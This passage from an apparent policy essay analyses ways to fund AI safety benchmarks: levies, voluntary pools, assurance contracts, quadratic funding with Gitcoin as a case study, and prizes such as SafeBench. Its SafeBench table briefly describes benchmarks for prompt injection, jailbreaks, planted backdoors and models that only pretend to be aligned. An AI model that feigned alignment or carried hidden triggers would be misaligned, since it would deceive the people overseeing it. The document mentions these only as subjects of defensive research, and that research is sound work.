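Restricting the test itself would be a stronger incentive. Suppose a consortium builds a $10 million benchmark and charges each of the ten developers $1 million to use it, while any developer that refuses has only an existing $1 million test. A developer that joins gets about $2.3 million in benefits for its $1 million fee, so all ten should join. The drawback is that the benchmark is then a club good. The consortium can reduce the harm by giving free licences to students and small nonprofits, who would never have paid $1 million.

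A consortium can also identify missing tests. In *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI*, Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues (2023) observed that outside evaluators working with leading developers seemed to study only extreme risks. They proposed a consortium of developers and evaluators that would set priorities and assign the work. Developers might still decline to pay for tests of risks they would rather not discuss.

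### Making every developer pay

Koivula and Tlaie propose an AI Assessment Fund that would take about 0.05% of each leading company's capital spending on general-purpose AI. At 2025 levels this would be roughly $10 million to $50 million per company, similar to what large American companies pay their financial auditors. The fund would choose and pay the assessors, so no developer could reward a lenient assessor with more business. It would also replace a company's assessors after a set period.

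The proposal is modelled on Germany's TÜV inspection system. After a boiler explosion at a brewery killed someone in 1865, more than 20 business owners founded an association to inspect steam boilers. The proposed fund would mainly pay for assessments of individual companies' AI models. It would produce open benchmarks only if its rules set aside money for them, though assessors would clearly find them useful.

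Koivula and Tlaie do not say that contributions would be compulsory, but they would probably have to be. A $10 million levy on ten equal developers would cost each of them $1 million. Under voluntary giving, each would pay $100,000 towards a $1 million benchmark. With the levy, each developer pays $900,000 more and gets $2.3 million more in benefits, a net gain of about $1.4 million, so all ten should vote for it.

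If the levy is voluntary, however, each does better by leaving. Suppose that the remaining members always choose the budget that is best for them as a group, which is $1 million per member:

| Members before one leaves | Budget before and after | Payment saved | Benefit lost | Gain from leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $10 million, then $9 million | $1 million | $105,000 | $895,000 |
| 5 | $5 million, then $4 million | $1 million | $223,000 | $777,000 |
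| 2 | $2 million, then $1 million | $1 million | $693,000 | $307,000 |

A developer is better off leaving a group of any size, so the group shrinks until one developer pays $1 million and the other nine pay nothing. A compulsory levy prevents this because a developer that leaves the group still has to pay.

Developers can still disagree about how large a compulsory levy should be. A developer that pays a share s of the budget, F, wants the budget to grow until its own benefit from one more dollar, v/F, equals s. With v at $1 million, as before, it wants a budget of $1 million divided by s. If ten developers each pay a tenth, they all want $10 million. Suppose instead that the levy is proportional to revenue and one developer earns half of the ten companies' revenue. If all ten still benefit equally, that developer wants a budget of only $2 million, while the other nine, who each pay about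 5.6%, want $18 million. All ten would again want $10 million if the large developer also received half of the benefits. Revenue is therefore a good basis for a levy to the extent that companies with more customers gain more from safety tests.

Revenue is also fairly easy to audit, but a revenue levy would miss a company that trains a powerful model and gives it away. A levy on the computing power used in training would cover that company, though the authorities would need reliable records of training runs. Under a levy on capital spending, a cloud company could owe a large amount for chips that it rents to other developers, while a developer that owns few chips would owe little. Koivula and Tlaie would count only spending related to general-purpose AI, which would leave companies some room to classify their spending favourably.

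A self-regulatory body could collect the money if companies had to belong to it. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed work on such a body in September. It would be modeled on FINRA, which oversees American brokerage firms and charges them fees. FINRA can do this because federal law requires most brokerage firms that deal with the public to join.

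The planned AI body would have no government oversight, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026). Its organisers had not settled the membership rules by late September, and they expected the first assessments to leave out Meta and many developers of open models, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. If the body charged fees on those terms, it would be a voluntary pool, and developers would have the same incentive to stay out. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a separate institution to fund and accredit evaluators. That institution would also need a reliable source of money.

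### Charging developers that cooperate

*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) proposes a voluntary way to raise money from AI developers. A "matchmaker" would help pairs of developers share computing power, data and technical discoveries, charge a fee for each deal, and spend the money on alignment research. The deals would speed up AI progress and leave less time for safety work, so the fee would equal the expected harm from the speed-up. Economists call such a charge a Pigouvian tax, after Arthur Pigou.

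Suppose a deal is worth a combined $100 million to two developers, who split the gains equally. Arranging it themselves would cost $60 million in searching, negotiating and checking on each other, while the matchmaker charges $40 million. Each developer gains $30 million through the matchmaker and $20 million without it, so both prefer to pay the fee.

This depends on the fee staying below the cost of dealing directly. Kapelko assumes it usually will, but the formula for the fee does not guarantee it. If a disaster would cost $1 trillion and the deal raises its probability by 1 in 10,000, the correct fee is $100 million. The developers would then arrange the deal themselves, still gain $20 million each, and pay nothing for safety. The voluntary fee is therefore least likely to work for the most dangerous deals, unless dealing directly is prohibitively expensive.

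Developers also have to keep using the matchmaker after it has introduced them. Kapelko proposes excluding anyone caught dealing directly. In the example, each developer would save $20 million by avoiding one fee but lose $30 million on every future deal. If there is one deal a year and each year's gain counts for 90% of the previous year's, the lost deals are worth $270 million today. The threat should work as long as the matchmaker can detect direct deals and expects to arrange many more.

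The last major assumption is that the funded research does not speed up AI progress much. Kapelko's model includes situations in which developers rush to release a system even though the expected result, counting possible disasters, is negative. The fund is supposed to improve safety fast enough to eliminate those situations. If too much of the research also makes models more capable, more money never achieves this, because it speeds up the race more than it improves safety. Even in the favourable case, doubling the number of deals cuts the time needed by only about 30% when safety research starts slowly.

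The paper makes a mathematical argument and reports no experiment or trial. Its scheme would also fund alignment research in general, so a matchmaker would need a separate rule reserving money for open datasets or tests. Still, charging for an excludable service is a sensible way to fund a public good, as membership fees also show, and the service need not speed up AI. Developers might pay for secure testing or for a service that shares reports of attacks.

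### Pledges that depend on other pledges

An assurance contract tackles free-riding by requiring contributors to pay what they pledged only if total pledges reach a threshold. Crowdfunding sites such as Kickstarter use this rule.

Suppose an organiser asks ten developers for $1 million each and will go ahead only if all ten sign. If the plan fails, the developers will have to use a $1 million benchmark that somebody else has paid for. Once nine have signed, the tenth gains $1.3 million after its payment if it signs and nothing if it refuses, because its refusal would cancel the whole project. Under an ordinary appeal, the same developer would have been $895,000 better off refusing, because its refusal would only have cut the budget by 10%.

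This works only if the developers believe the organiser would cancel. With nine signatures and $9 million, each signer would still gain about $1.2 million by going ahead without the tenth. The tenth developer can foresee this and hold out. The threat to cancel is also less believable here than on a crowdfunding site, because large companies that talk regularly will find it easier to renegotiate than thousands of strangers would.

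Requiring everyone's signature also gives every company a veto. If each of the ten has a 90% chance of signing, independently of the others, there is a 35% chance that all of them will. An organiser who needed only eight signatures, at $1.25 million each, would have a 93% chance of getting them. But then two companies could use the benchmark for free, and all ten might wait, hoping to be one of them.

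Another weakness is that a developer has no reason to sign if it expects someone else to refuse. Alex Tabarrok addressed this in *The Private Provision of Public Goods via Dominant Assurance Contracts* (1998). The organiser promises to pay a bonus to everyone who signed if the project misses its threshold. With a bonus of $50,000, a developer's gains are:

| What the other nine do | If it signs | If it refuses |
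|---|---|---|
| All sign | $1.3 million | Nothing |
| At least one refuses | $50,000 | Nothing |

Signing is the "dominant" choice, meaning that each developer does better by signing whatever the others do. If all ten recognise this, they all sign and the organiser pays no bonuses. If one refuses, the organiser owes the other nine $450,000. A foundation could reasonably take that risk for a good chance of raising $10 million from developers.

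*Early Refund Bonuses Increase Successful Crowdfunding* (Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas, 2021) found support for a version of the idea in laboratory experiments. Companies have motives that these experiments leave out. A developer that expects a poor score may prefer that the benchmark never exist, and $50,000 won't change that. Rivals who know this may sign just to collect the bonus.

An organiser can negotiate with ten companies individually, learn roughly what each would pay, and hold them to a written contract. A dominant assurance contract is worth trying for a test that all of them already want, such as a shared set of attacks on AI agents. The contract should cover several years of renewal, because otherwise the organiser would have to get every company to sign again for the next edition. A levy is more likely to work for tests that some developers would rather avoid.

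### Agreements among competitors

Any voluntary pool is an agreement among competitors, so antitrust law may apply. Paying jointly for a test is less worrying than agreeing on prices, but members could use meetings about the test to exchange release plans or coordinate a slowdown. They could also write a standard that smaller rivals cannot afford to meet. Kapelko's scheme carries more legal risk because competitors would share valuable technology and exclude those who make their own arrangements.

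Koivula and Tlaie would reduce the antitrust risk by having an independent nonprofit run the pool with advice from industry and civil society. The nonprofit could keep each company's confidential information from the others and open the tests to non-members on equal terms. A levy set by law would avoid much of the antitrust risk, because the companies would not be agreeing among themselves on what to pay.

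Koivula and Tlaie cite Meridian's role in the AI Safety Fund as their precedent for independent management, but Meridian had announced its closure the month before they published their proposal. A pool's founding agreement should therefore name a successor manager that the contributors do not control.

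## Quadratic funding

A levy can raise enough money for safety tests, but someone must still choose which tests to buy. Quadratic funding lets donors choose. A sponsor, such as a foundation, sets up a matching pool, and people give to the projects they value. A formula then divides the pool among the projects, giving more to a project with many small donors than to one that raises the same total from a few large donors. Buterin and colleagues proposed it for software, news media, political campaigns and other public goods. Gitcoin, a crowdfunding site for software linked to the Ethereum blockchain, has used it since 2019, so most of the evidence comes from blockchain projects.

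### The formula

If each donor i gives an amount c_i, the project receives a total of

F = (Σ√c_i)²

To calculate F, the sponsor adds up the square roots of the donations and squares the sum. The donations cover part of F and the pool covers the rest. A project with a single $100 donor gets no match, because squaring the root of 100 gives 100. If four donors give $25 each, the donations still total $100, but the project receives (5 + 5 + 5 + 5)², or $400, of which $300 comes from the pool.

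To see why this deals with free-riding, let V_i(F) be what the project is worth to donor i when its budget is F. The donor chooses c_i to make V_i(F) − c_i as large as possible. One more dollar from this donor raises F by Σ√c_j / √c_i dollars, so the donor stops giving when

V_i′(F) = √c_i / Σ√c_j

The left side is donor i's marginal benefit, and the right side is donor i's share of the sum of the square roots. The shares add up to one, so the marginal benefits do too, which is Samuelson's condition for the efficient amount of a public good.

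In the ten-developer example, each developer has an equal share, so v/F must equal one-tenth and the budget F must be $10 million. Each developer gives $100,000 and the pool adds $9 million. A developer that gave nothing would save $100,000 but lose about $211,000 in benefits, because the budget would fall to $8.1 million. Each developer still gets only a tenth of the benefit from an extra dollar of funding, but under quadratic funding, an extra dollar from one developer raises the budget by ten dollars.

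A flat match of nine dollars for every dollar given would also produce $10 million here, but only if the sponsor knew beforehand that ten developers would benefit equally. With a hundred developers, the flat match would have to be 99 to one, while the quadratic formula adjusts automatically. The formula also works when v differs between developers. If one developer's v is $3 million and the other nine each have a v of $1 million, the first gives $750,000, each of the others gives about $83,000, and the budget reaches the optimum of $12 million, instead of the $3 million that ordinary voluntary giving would raise.

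### What the proof assumes

The formula needs a sponsor with $9 million, and the proof assumes that raising this money does not change how donors behave. That is reasonable if a foundation pays. If the ten developers have to cover the match through a levy split equally among them, each will give less to keep the levy down. The budget then comes to about $5.3 million, roughly half the optimum.

Donors must also consider only their own benefit and make no deals with each other, and the sponsor must be able to verify their identities. Donors must know what a project is worth to them, which is hard when they are choosing between benchmarks whose items are secret or whose errors nobody has looked for. Buterin and colleagues also assume that society has already dealt with inequality in some other way. A small nonprofit that badly needs a test but has no money to give has no influence on the result.

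The proof also assumes that each extra dollar is worth a little less than the one before. This may not hold for a benchmark, because half of one may be worth almost nothing. Donors may therefore hold back until they expect others to pay for the rest. Buterin and colleagues suggest letting donors withdraw their money until a project reaches a workable budget, which adds an assurance contract to the formula.

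### When the pool is too small

Matching pools are limited, but under the formula, doubling the number of donors roughly quadruples the match. If 100 people give $10 each, their project should receive $100,000, but if 200 people do so, it should receive $400,000. Gitcoin therefore divides every match by the same number, k, chosen so that the matches add up to the pool. If k is 20, a project gets five cents for every dollar of match calculated by the formula.

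Pasquini (2020), in *Quadratic Funding and Matching Funds Requirements*, tracked k through two Gitcoin rounds. In the first round, in September 2020, the promised matches in the main categories exceeded the pools within four days. By the end, k was close to 20 for applications and infrastructure and close to 12 for community projects. Partway through, new sponsors raised each of these pools from about $120,000 to $150,000, but this barely affected k, and donors did not give more in response. In the second round, in December, the number of donors quadrupled to almost 5,000 while the pools shrank to about $100,000. k ended at about 50 in two main categories and 120 in the third.

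With k at 20, the ten developers would each still give $100,000 and the pool would add $450,000, for a budget of $1.45 million. That is far below the optimum, but an ordinary grant of $450,000 would add nothing to the total in the same model, because the developers would cut their own gifts by the same amount.

However, this comparison holds only if the developers treat k as fixed. If the benchmark is the only project in the round, it will receive the whole $450,000 as long as at least two developers give any amount. The match is then an ordinary grant, and developers that notice this will cut their gifts. If there are several projects, a donation to one mostly takes matching money away from the others. A fixed pool is therefore better for dividing a sponsor's money than for increasing other donors' contributions.

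Buterin and colleagues argued that scaling down every quadratic funding match would leave the split between projects roughly optimal. But Pasquini shows that the split is further from optimal when money is short, when there are many donors, and when some projects rely on a few large gifts while others have many equal ones.

If donors behave as the theory assumes, their gifts show how much one more dollar would be worth to each project's supporters. An ideal split would make this value the same for every project. In a small September category where k was only about 2, it averaged $1.93, with a standard deviation of 11 cents. In December's community category, it averaged $25, with a standard deviation of $21. By the formula's standard, Gitcoin could have done much more good in the community category by moving money between projects.

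### False identities and collusion

The formula gives a project a larger match when the same total comes from more donors, so one person can profit by posing as many. Someone who controls a project and donates $1,000 to it under 100 false identities, $10 from each, receives $100,000. Security researchers call this a Sybil attack. Dividing the match by 20 reduces the profit, but the fraudster still recovers the $1,000 and gains $4,950.

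Buterin and colleagues calculate that fraud needs at least k identities to be profitable, which would be 20 here. Their calculation leaves out the donations, which also go to the project. When these are included, even two false identities make a profit. The practical defence is to make identities expensive to fake. In this example, the attack stops being profitable when each false identity costs more than about $50, and this threshold rises with the size of the match.

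Identity checks do not stop real people from conspiring. In one of Buterin and colleagues' examples, 100 people each give $1,000 to a project they jointly own, under a rule that pays a tenth of the amount set by the full quadratic funding formula. The project gets $1 million, or $10,000 per member, so each member gains $9,000 after subtracting their contribution. A member who secretly gives nothing gains $9,801, which is $801 more than they would gain by contributing. If enough members reason this way, the conspiracy fails.

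That protection depends on the match being small. Under the full formula the project would get $10 million, and a member who kept $1,000 would lose $1,990 of the proceeds. A sponsor that fully funds its matching pool to make the match efficient also gives conspirators less reason to defect.

Repeated rounds also help people collude, because a group can use the next round to punish a member who breaks the agreement. Pasquini looked in Gitcoin's data for a mild form of collusion, in which people raising money for their own projects back each other. About a fifth of the donations that project teams made to other projects came back to them. Pasquini calls this figure a lower bound in one place, because the data may miss some team members, and an upper limit on strategic giving in another.

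Mutual support can be innocent, because people who work on similar software know and value each other's work. If the support were mainly strategic, teams should have preferred partners in other categories, who were not competing for the same pool. Only one of the three main categories showed this preference, and another showed the reverse. The evidence for an organised exchange of favours is therefore weak, though a fifth is high enough to be worth monitoring.

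### Popular projects at Gitcoin

Gitcoin's rounds usually have a pool of $50,000 to $200,000. Staff and volunteers vet the projects first, and most rounds limit how much of the pool one project can take. Miller, Weyl and Kanich (2025) interviewed eight round managers who did not work for Gitcoin for *Fair Decisions through Plurality*. When asked open questions about what they liked and disliked, six said the formula gave too much to the most popular projects, and several called it a "popularity contest".

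The managers explained that donors do not have time to read every description, so they give to projects they recognise or have a connection with. A team can then raise more by advertising than by improving its software. One of the six added that advertising works only once or twice, because donors eventually notice when a team delivers nothing. Eight people are a small sample, but the managers had seen the formula in use and, unlike donors and applicants, had no favourite project to defend.

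Gitcoin's own figures support this. *Social contract of the gitcoin public goods treasury* (2026), a history of the matching pool, describes a round with 758 projects in which Gitcoin capped each match for the first time, at 2.5% of the pool. Ten projects reached the cap, and about $414,000 that they would otherwise have received went to the other 748. These rough figures imply that, without the cap, the ten would have taken more than half of a pool of about $1 million. A cap is a crude remedy because it treats a project that many people need the same as one that is merely famous.

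Miller and colleagues also prove that the formula overfunds a project when its donors care about one another. Suppose ten donors get the same benefits as the ten developers, but each also values a dollar of benefit to any other donor at ten cents. Each then acts as if the project were worth 1.9 times as much, and the budget rises from $10 million to $19 million. The extra $9 million brings only about $6.4 million in benefits. Sympathy improves ordinary voluntary giving, which raises too little, but the quadratic formula already corrects for selfishness, so sympathy leads to overfunding. If the matching pool is fixed, the excess reduces other projects' matches.

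### Discounting donors who are alike

Miller and colleagues designed connection-oriented quadratic funding, a variant that gives less weight to agreement among similar people. The sponsor sorts donors into groups. For each pair of groups, the formula adds up the donations from people in the first group but not the second, adds up those from people in the second but not the first, and takes the square root of the product of the two sums. The project's match is the total of these square roots over all pairs, so it grows only when people from different groups support the project.

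Suppose four people give $10 each. If each belongs to a separate group, the match is $120, as under the original formula. If they form two groups of two, the match is $40, and if they all belong to one group, there is no match. As before, Gitcoin scales these amounts to fit its pool.

Choosing the groups is the hard part. Gitcoin tried grouping donors by the events and organisations they had joined, using public blockchain records, but only about 20% of donors had any. It then tried grouping people who gave to exactly the same set of projects, but colluding donors could avoid being grouped by each adding a tiny gift to a different project. Gitcoin settled on treating each project's donors as a group, with each person's weight in it depending on how much of their money went to that project.

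All eight managers thought the variant distributed money better than the original. Half worried that it would discourage participation, since advertising and small donations no longer reliably increased a project's match. One pointed out that it also penalises people who independently reach the same conclusion about which teams deliver results.

Gitcoin's round managers could choose the formula. Between late 2023 and the study, Gitcoin hosted 38 rounds that gave away about $4.5 million. Managers used the variant, or a blend of it with the original, in 32 of those rounds, which gave away about $4 million. The paper reports an adoption rate of 89%, which matches these 32 rounds' share of the money, though they made up 84% of the rounds.

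The paper also reports simulations of 25 donors in five groups, who cared about each other to varying degrees. The variant produced more total welfare than either the original formula or plain donations throughout the range tested, even when group membership poorly predicted who cared about whom. But the simulations had one project and an unlimited pool, so they did not test the managers' complaint about how projects compete for a limited pool.

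All of this evidence comes from people with a stake in the variant. One of the three authors worked part-time for Gitcoin during part of the project, and Weyl also helped invent the original formula. The managers may have been reluctant to criticise the variant to its designers. The managers' continued use of it is better evidence than their praise, but it shows only that they preferred the variant to the original formula, not to a panel of experts.

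### What became of Gitcoin

Gitcoin's first round, in February 2019, had a $25,000 pool, to which 200 donors added $13,000. Gitcoin's founder, Kevin Owocki, estimates in *[temp check] gtc retrospective* (2026) that the platform had channelled $72 million to open-source software and other public goods by its fifteenth round. Crowdfund Insider's *Ethereum focused Open-Source Funding Platform Gitcoin to Close Primary Software Dev Unit* (2025) gives a lower figure of more than $60 million, though for a later date.

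The matching funds came first from the Ethereum Foundation, then mostly from cryptocurrency companies and wealthy holders. By November 2021 the pool held about $15 million. Sponsors had motives besides charity, such as showing that Ethereum could pay for public goods. The formula did not have to solve free-riding among sponsors, because a boom had made so many of them rich.

Gitcoin shrank after the boom ended. In 2025 it closed the division that built software for running grant rounds, because the division's costs had exceeded its revenue for some time (Gitcoin, 2025, *Focusing Gitcoin's Future*). It asked other funders to contribute to its October 2025 round, and they committed $632,500, or 35% of the total. Gitcoin committed the remaining $1,175,000.

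Mathilda DV.eth (2026), in *[PROPOSAL] Gitcoin d/acc 2026 Funding Initiative*, then proposed replacing the existing grants programme with a series of smaller campaigns on "d/acc", a movement to speed up technologies that protect people from other technologies, including AI. This would bring Gitcoin closer to AI safety but further from quadratic funding. Organisers would choose who could apply and pay teams as they met milestones. A committee, a council of experts, or a vote combined with an expert filter would select the winners. One reader calculated that the draft set aside $150,000 for matching, compared with more than $1 million for Gitcoin's running costs that year.

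By the summer the plan had changed again. In June, Gitcoin's *Funding What Matters in the Age of AI* (2026) called the transition to AI the next major challenge for public goods. In July, Gitcoin's *The First-Principles Theory of Change* (2026) proposed a platform to help professionals displaced by AI find work and mutual aid in their own towns. *Transition Stewards Meetings* (2026), notes from Gitcoin's advisers, records that the product would probably have a new name. Gitcoin had about $6.8 million for its own costs and $10 million in the matching pool. It had not decided whether to keep the Gitcoin brand, pass it to another organisation or close it, and planned to review its spending on the new product in December.

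Owocki blames both the market and the organisation. He writes that demand for tools to fund public goods "completely evaporated" as the price of Ethereum's currency stagnated and investors moved to AI. Gitcoin was also spending $1.2 million a month at one point, and its members fought over budgets and direction. At that rate, it would spend $3.6 million in three months. *Three Fundamental Problems in Ethereum Public Goods Funding*, by dwddao, sejalrekhan97 and colleagues, reports that the fifteenth round gave away $4.4 million. This comparison overstates what a round cost to run, because Gitcoin's spending also covered software and other work.

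Gitcoin's troubles therefore don't clearly show that the formula is flawed. Other platforms, including Octant, Giveth and Artizen, still use it or something like it. Gitcoin's experience does show that a quadratic fund is only as reliable as its sponsors. Cryptocurrency fortunes paid for its matches, and an AI safety pool that relied on fortunes made from AI companies would be vulnerable in the same way.

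Gitcoin has started experimenting with spending only the income from its pool. It put $1 million into a joint fund with Octant, which added another $1 million. At the 4.5% return that Gitcoin assumes, the fund would earn $90,000 a year. That income is steadier than sponsors' gifts, but it is less than the £90,000 that Arcadia Impact wanted for three months' work on Inspect Evals.

### Few donors, interested donors and dull work

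Quadratic funding works best when many people each benefit a little and can judge what they are paying for. Preference data in a neglected language with many speakers could qualify, because those speakers can tell whether the example answers sound right. Small donations from them would reveal demand that developers and foreign foundations might miss.

Most safety tests have a few specialised users. In a hypothetical round with a $100,000 pool and two projects, 500 people give $10 each to a well-known chatbot test, and 20 specialists give $50 each to a plan to repair an evaluation that laboratories use every week. The repair project raises a fifth as much from donors as the chatbot test, but it gets only about $760 of the pool, while the chatbot test gets more than $99,000.

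This would be the right division if the gifts reflected everyone's benefits. They probably wouldn't, because many users are institutions. A government institute might save hundreds of hours thanks to the repairs but have no budget for crowdfunding. Connection-oriented funding could make this worse by discounting agreement among the few people qualified to judge a biosecurity test, since they tend to know each other and support the same projects.

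The donors with the most money are the developers whose models the benchmarks test. Suppose one of the ten developers gives its $100,000 through 100 employees at $1,000 each. The company spends the same amount, but its chosen benchmark's total funding under the formula rises from $10 million to $36.1 million. Identity checks would not catch the employees, because they are real people, and many might sincerely think the benchmark is a good test. If the matching pool is fixed, the extra money would come from benchmarks that the company likes less.

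Developers would have even more power over a benchmark's funding if the sponsor allowed negative donations, which Buterin and colleagues discuss as a way for people to oppose harmful projects and expose fraud. If nine developers give $100,000 each, the benchmark receives $8.1 million. A tenth developer that expects a poor score could spend $100,000 against the benchmark and cut its funding to $6.4 million. A fund for safety tests should therefore not allow negative donations.

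Quadratic funding also suits maintenance poorly. A broken software library is hard to advertise, and the people who can fix it may be bad at campaigning. Owocki himself describes the formula's known failure as "rewarding whoever already has an audience". Rounds also happen at intervals, while software can break at any time. According to dwddao and colleagues, the early rounds tired out donors and project teams, and left teams unsure of their income between rounds. Octant is comparing continuous payments with one-off grants, which could produce better evidence on this.

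A sponsor could deal with much of this through its rules. It could count each company and its staff as one donor, or refuse to match money from developers. It could keep a separate pool for repairs, so maintainers compete only with each other. It could also restrict donations to people who have used the resource, although use is hard to prove when downloads are free.

Strict checks could also exclude genuine supporters. A developer who had raised money in several Gitcoin rounds for a different blockchain replied to Owocki's retrospective that the matching system did not properly recognise supporters from outside Ethereum. Alignment researchers in countries with few established institutions could have the same problem. A sponsor that vets the projects, the donors and their employers also makes many of the judgements that quadratic funding was supposed to leave to others. For a pool of a few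 hundred thousand dollars, it may be cheaper to ask a dozen users of the tests which ones need money.

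## Prizes and competitions

Prizes are a form of pull funding, so judges see the finished work before the sponsor pays. Donors in a quadratic funding round mostly judge descriptions of planned work.

### Fixed targets and best entries

A target prize goes to whoever meets a condition that the sponsor announced in advance. In 1714, for example, the British Parliament offered £20,000 for a way to find a ship's longitude to within half a degree. If nobody meets the condition, the sponsor keeps the money. A best-entry prize goes to the strongest entries submitted by a deadline. The sponsor doesn't need to define success precisely, but may pay for mediocre work in a weak year. Both kinds differ from retroactive funding, which rewards finished work without announcing a target, and from an advance market commitment, a promise to buy a product.

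A team that cares only about the money should enter if

p · V ≥ c

where V is the prize, p is the team's chance of winning and c is the cost of entering. Most teams also get something else from the work, such as a published paper or a test they can use themselves. If that is worth b, the condition becomes b + p · V ≥ c. A team whose b already exceeds c would do the work without a prize, so the prize is only a bonus. The prize causes new work when b falls short of c by no more than p · V.

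### Duplicated effort and secrecy

In the earlier example, a benchmark cost $1 million and had an even chance of proving useful, so a single team needed a prize of at least $2 million. Now suppose several teams try independently, each with the same cost and chance of success. If more than one succeeds, each successful team is equally likely to win the prize.

| Teams | Chance that at least one succeeds | Each team's chance of winning | Smallest prize that keeps them all in |
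|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | $2.0 million |
| 2 | 75% | 37.5% | $2.7 million |
| 3 | 87.5% | 29.2% | $3.4 million |
| 4 | 93.8% | 23.4% | $4.3 million |

Suppose a useful benchmark is worth $5 million to its users, and each team that tries to build one spends $1 million and has an independent 50% chance of success. The second team raises the chance of getting a benchmark by 25 percentage points, which is worth $1.25 million and justifies its cost. The third team adds only $625,000 in expected benefits and the fourth about $310,000. But if the sponsor offers a $5 million prize, all four will enter, and the last two will spend $2 million to add about $940,000 in benefits. To attract exactly two teams, the sponsor must set the prize between about $2.7 million and $3.4 million, which requires knowing the teams' costs and chances, whereas with grants it could simply fund two teams.

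Competition also discourages sharing. Suppose two teams are competing for $3 million, and one could publish a tool that would raise its rival's chance of success from 50% to 70%. Publishing would lower its own chance of winning from 37.5% to 32.5%, an expected loss of $150,000. The chance of getting a useful benchmark would rise from 75% to 85%, which is worth $500,000 to users, but the team has no reason to consider that benefit. A sponsor could make publishing worthwhile by paying the team slightly more than $150,000 for the tool.

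### What theory and history show

Wright (1983), in *The Economics of Invention Incentives*, compared patents, prizes and research contracts when researchers know things the government doesn't. A contract lets the government choose how many teams will work on a problem. A prize uses what researchers know about their own costs and chances, but may attract too many researchers. A patent also uses what they know about an invention's value, but its owner can charge users, which would defeat the purpose of an open benchmark. The choice between a grant and a prize therefore depends partly on whether the sponsor or the researchers know better who should work on the problem.

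No type of incentive is best in general. Maurer and Scotchmer's *Procuring Knowledge* (2003) reviewed historical and modern examples and concluded that incentives can be compared only within a specific creative setting. Prizes can encourage invention. *Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (2012), by Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, studied a century of prizes from the Royal Agricultural Society of England. It found that the prizes attracted many more entries and appeared to improve the quality of patents in the same fields, and that medals mattered more than money. Khan's *Inventing Ideas* (2020) is more sceptical, arguing that the judges of historical prizes were often biased and rewarded inventions of little commercial value.

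The longitude prize shows how judges can delay payment. The clockmaker John Harrison built a watch that kept time well enough at sea to qualify, but the board in charge demanded more tests and withheld half the money. He got his last payment from Parliament in 1773, when he was 80.

*Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, 2011) examined 9,661 software contests. Adding competitors made each one try less hard, but it also raised the chance that someone would find an exceptional solution. The second effect was stronger when it was unclear how to solve the problem. A contest might therefore be a good way to find a new kind of test for deceptive models, but a poor way to get 500 more items for an existing one.

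### SafeBench

The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, twice tried offering a prize for benchmarks. The first contest offered between $100,000 and $500,000 for ideas, with support from the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund tied to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The center cancelled that contest, apparently because it lost the funding. Entrants therefore faced the risk of cancellation as well as the risk of losing.

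The second contest, SafeBench, opened in March 2024 and accepted entries until February 2025. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, provided $250,000. Nearly 100 entries arrived, according to the Center for AI Safety's *An Open Letter Attempts to Block OpenAI Restructuring*, a newsletter that also announced the eight winners in April 2025:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Prize |
|---|---|---|
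| Cybench | Hacking skills, with 40 professional-level tasks | $50,000 |
| AgentDojo | Whether AI agents resist malicious instructions in the material they read | $50,000 |
| BackdoorLLM | Whether someone has planted hidden behaviour in a model | $50,000 |
| CVE-Bench | Ability to exploit 40 serious flaws in real web software | $20,000 |
| JailBreakV | Whether jailbreaks written for text also work on models that read images | $20,000 |
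| Poser | Methods for detecting models that only pretend to be aligned | $20,000 |
| Situational Awareness Dataset | What a model knows about itself and its circumstances | $20,000 |
| BioLP-bench | Ability to find mistakes in biological laboratory procedures | $20,000 |

The judges considered how clearly a benchmark assessed safety, how much good would come from progress on it, and how easy its measurements were to evaluate. Entrants also had to measure safety separately from general capability, because otherwise a developer could raise its score just by building a more powerful model. Entrants earned no credit under these criteria for a plan to maintain the benchmark.

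SafeBench required entrants to publish their code and data, except that the organisers would decide case by case for benchmarks dealing with dangerous capabilities. All eight winners' papers, code and datasets are public. A prize of this size may be better at getting teams to release benchmarks than to start them, since releasing a finished benchmark costs far less than building one.

The prize money came to about $2,500 per entry, so a team with an average chance of winning could expect about that much, which would pay for a few days of work. A strong team could expect more, but even a 50% chance of a first prize is worth only $25,000.

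A benchmark can cost millions of dollars to build. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, gave Stanford University $2,937,000 to develop a benchmark for AI hacking skills. It also gave $2,077,350 to New York University, $800,000 to the University of Illinois and $400,000 to the company Straumli for similar work. The average SafeBench entry had an 8% chance of winning. At those odds, a prize would have to be $5 million for a team's expected winnings to cover even Straumli's $400,000.

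The timing also suggests that SafeBench mostly rewarded work that was already under way or had other funding. Only benchmarks released after the contest opened could enter, but the JailBreakV paper appeared within about two weeks of the opening, Poser in May and AgentDojo in June. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) acknowledges support for two of its six authors from a Swiss defence technology agency and the Swiss National Science Foundation.

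Besides its $50,000 prize, Cybench had funding from Open Philanthropy, which Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *Cybench*. Good Ventures' *Stanford University — LLM Cybersecurity Benchmark* dates the $2.9 million grant to July 2024, a month before the paper appeared, so the grant probably covered later projects too. The prize equalled less than 2% of the grant. Daniel Kang, who led the Illinois project, also led the team behind CVE-Bench.

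The prospect of a prize may still have led teams to finish sooner, write better instructions or publish data they would otherwise have kept private. Some of the 90 or so losing teams may also have started work because of the contest. To find out, a sponsor could ask entrants at registration what they had already built and who was paying for it.

### What became of Cybench and AgentDojo

Cybench uses tasks from four "capture the flag" competitions, in which people break into deliberately vulnerable software to find secret text. An AI agent gets a description, some files and a computer to work on, and passes if it finds the text. Cybench measures each task's difficulty by how long the first human team took to solve it, which ranged from 2 minutes to almost 25 hours. It also divides the tasks into smaller steps for partial credit, and includes a script for each task that checks that it can still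 be solved.

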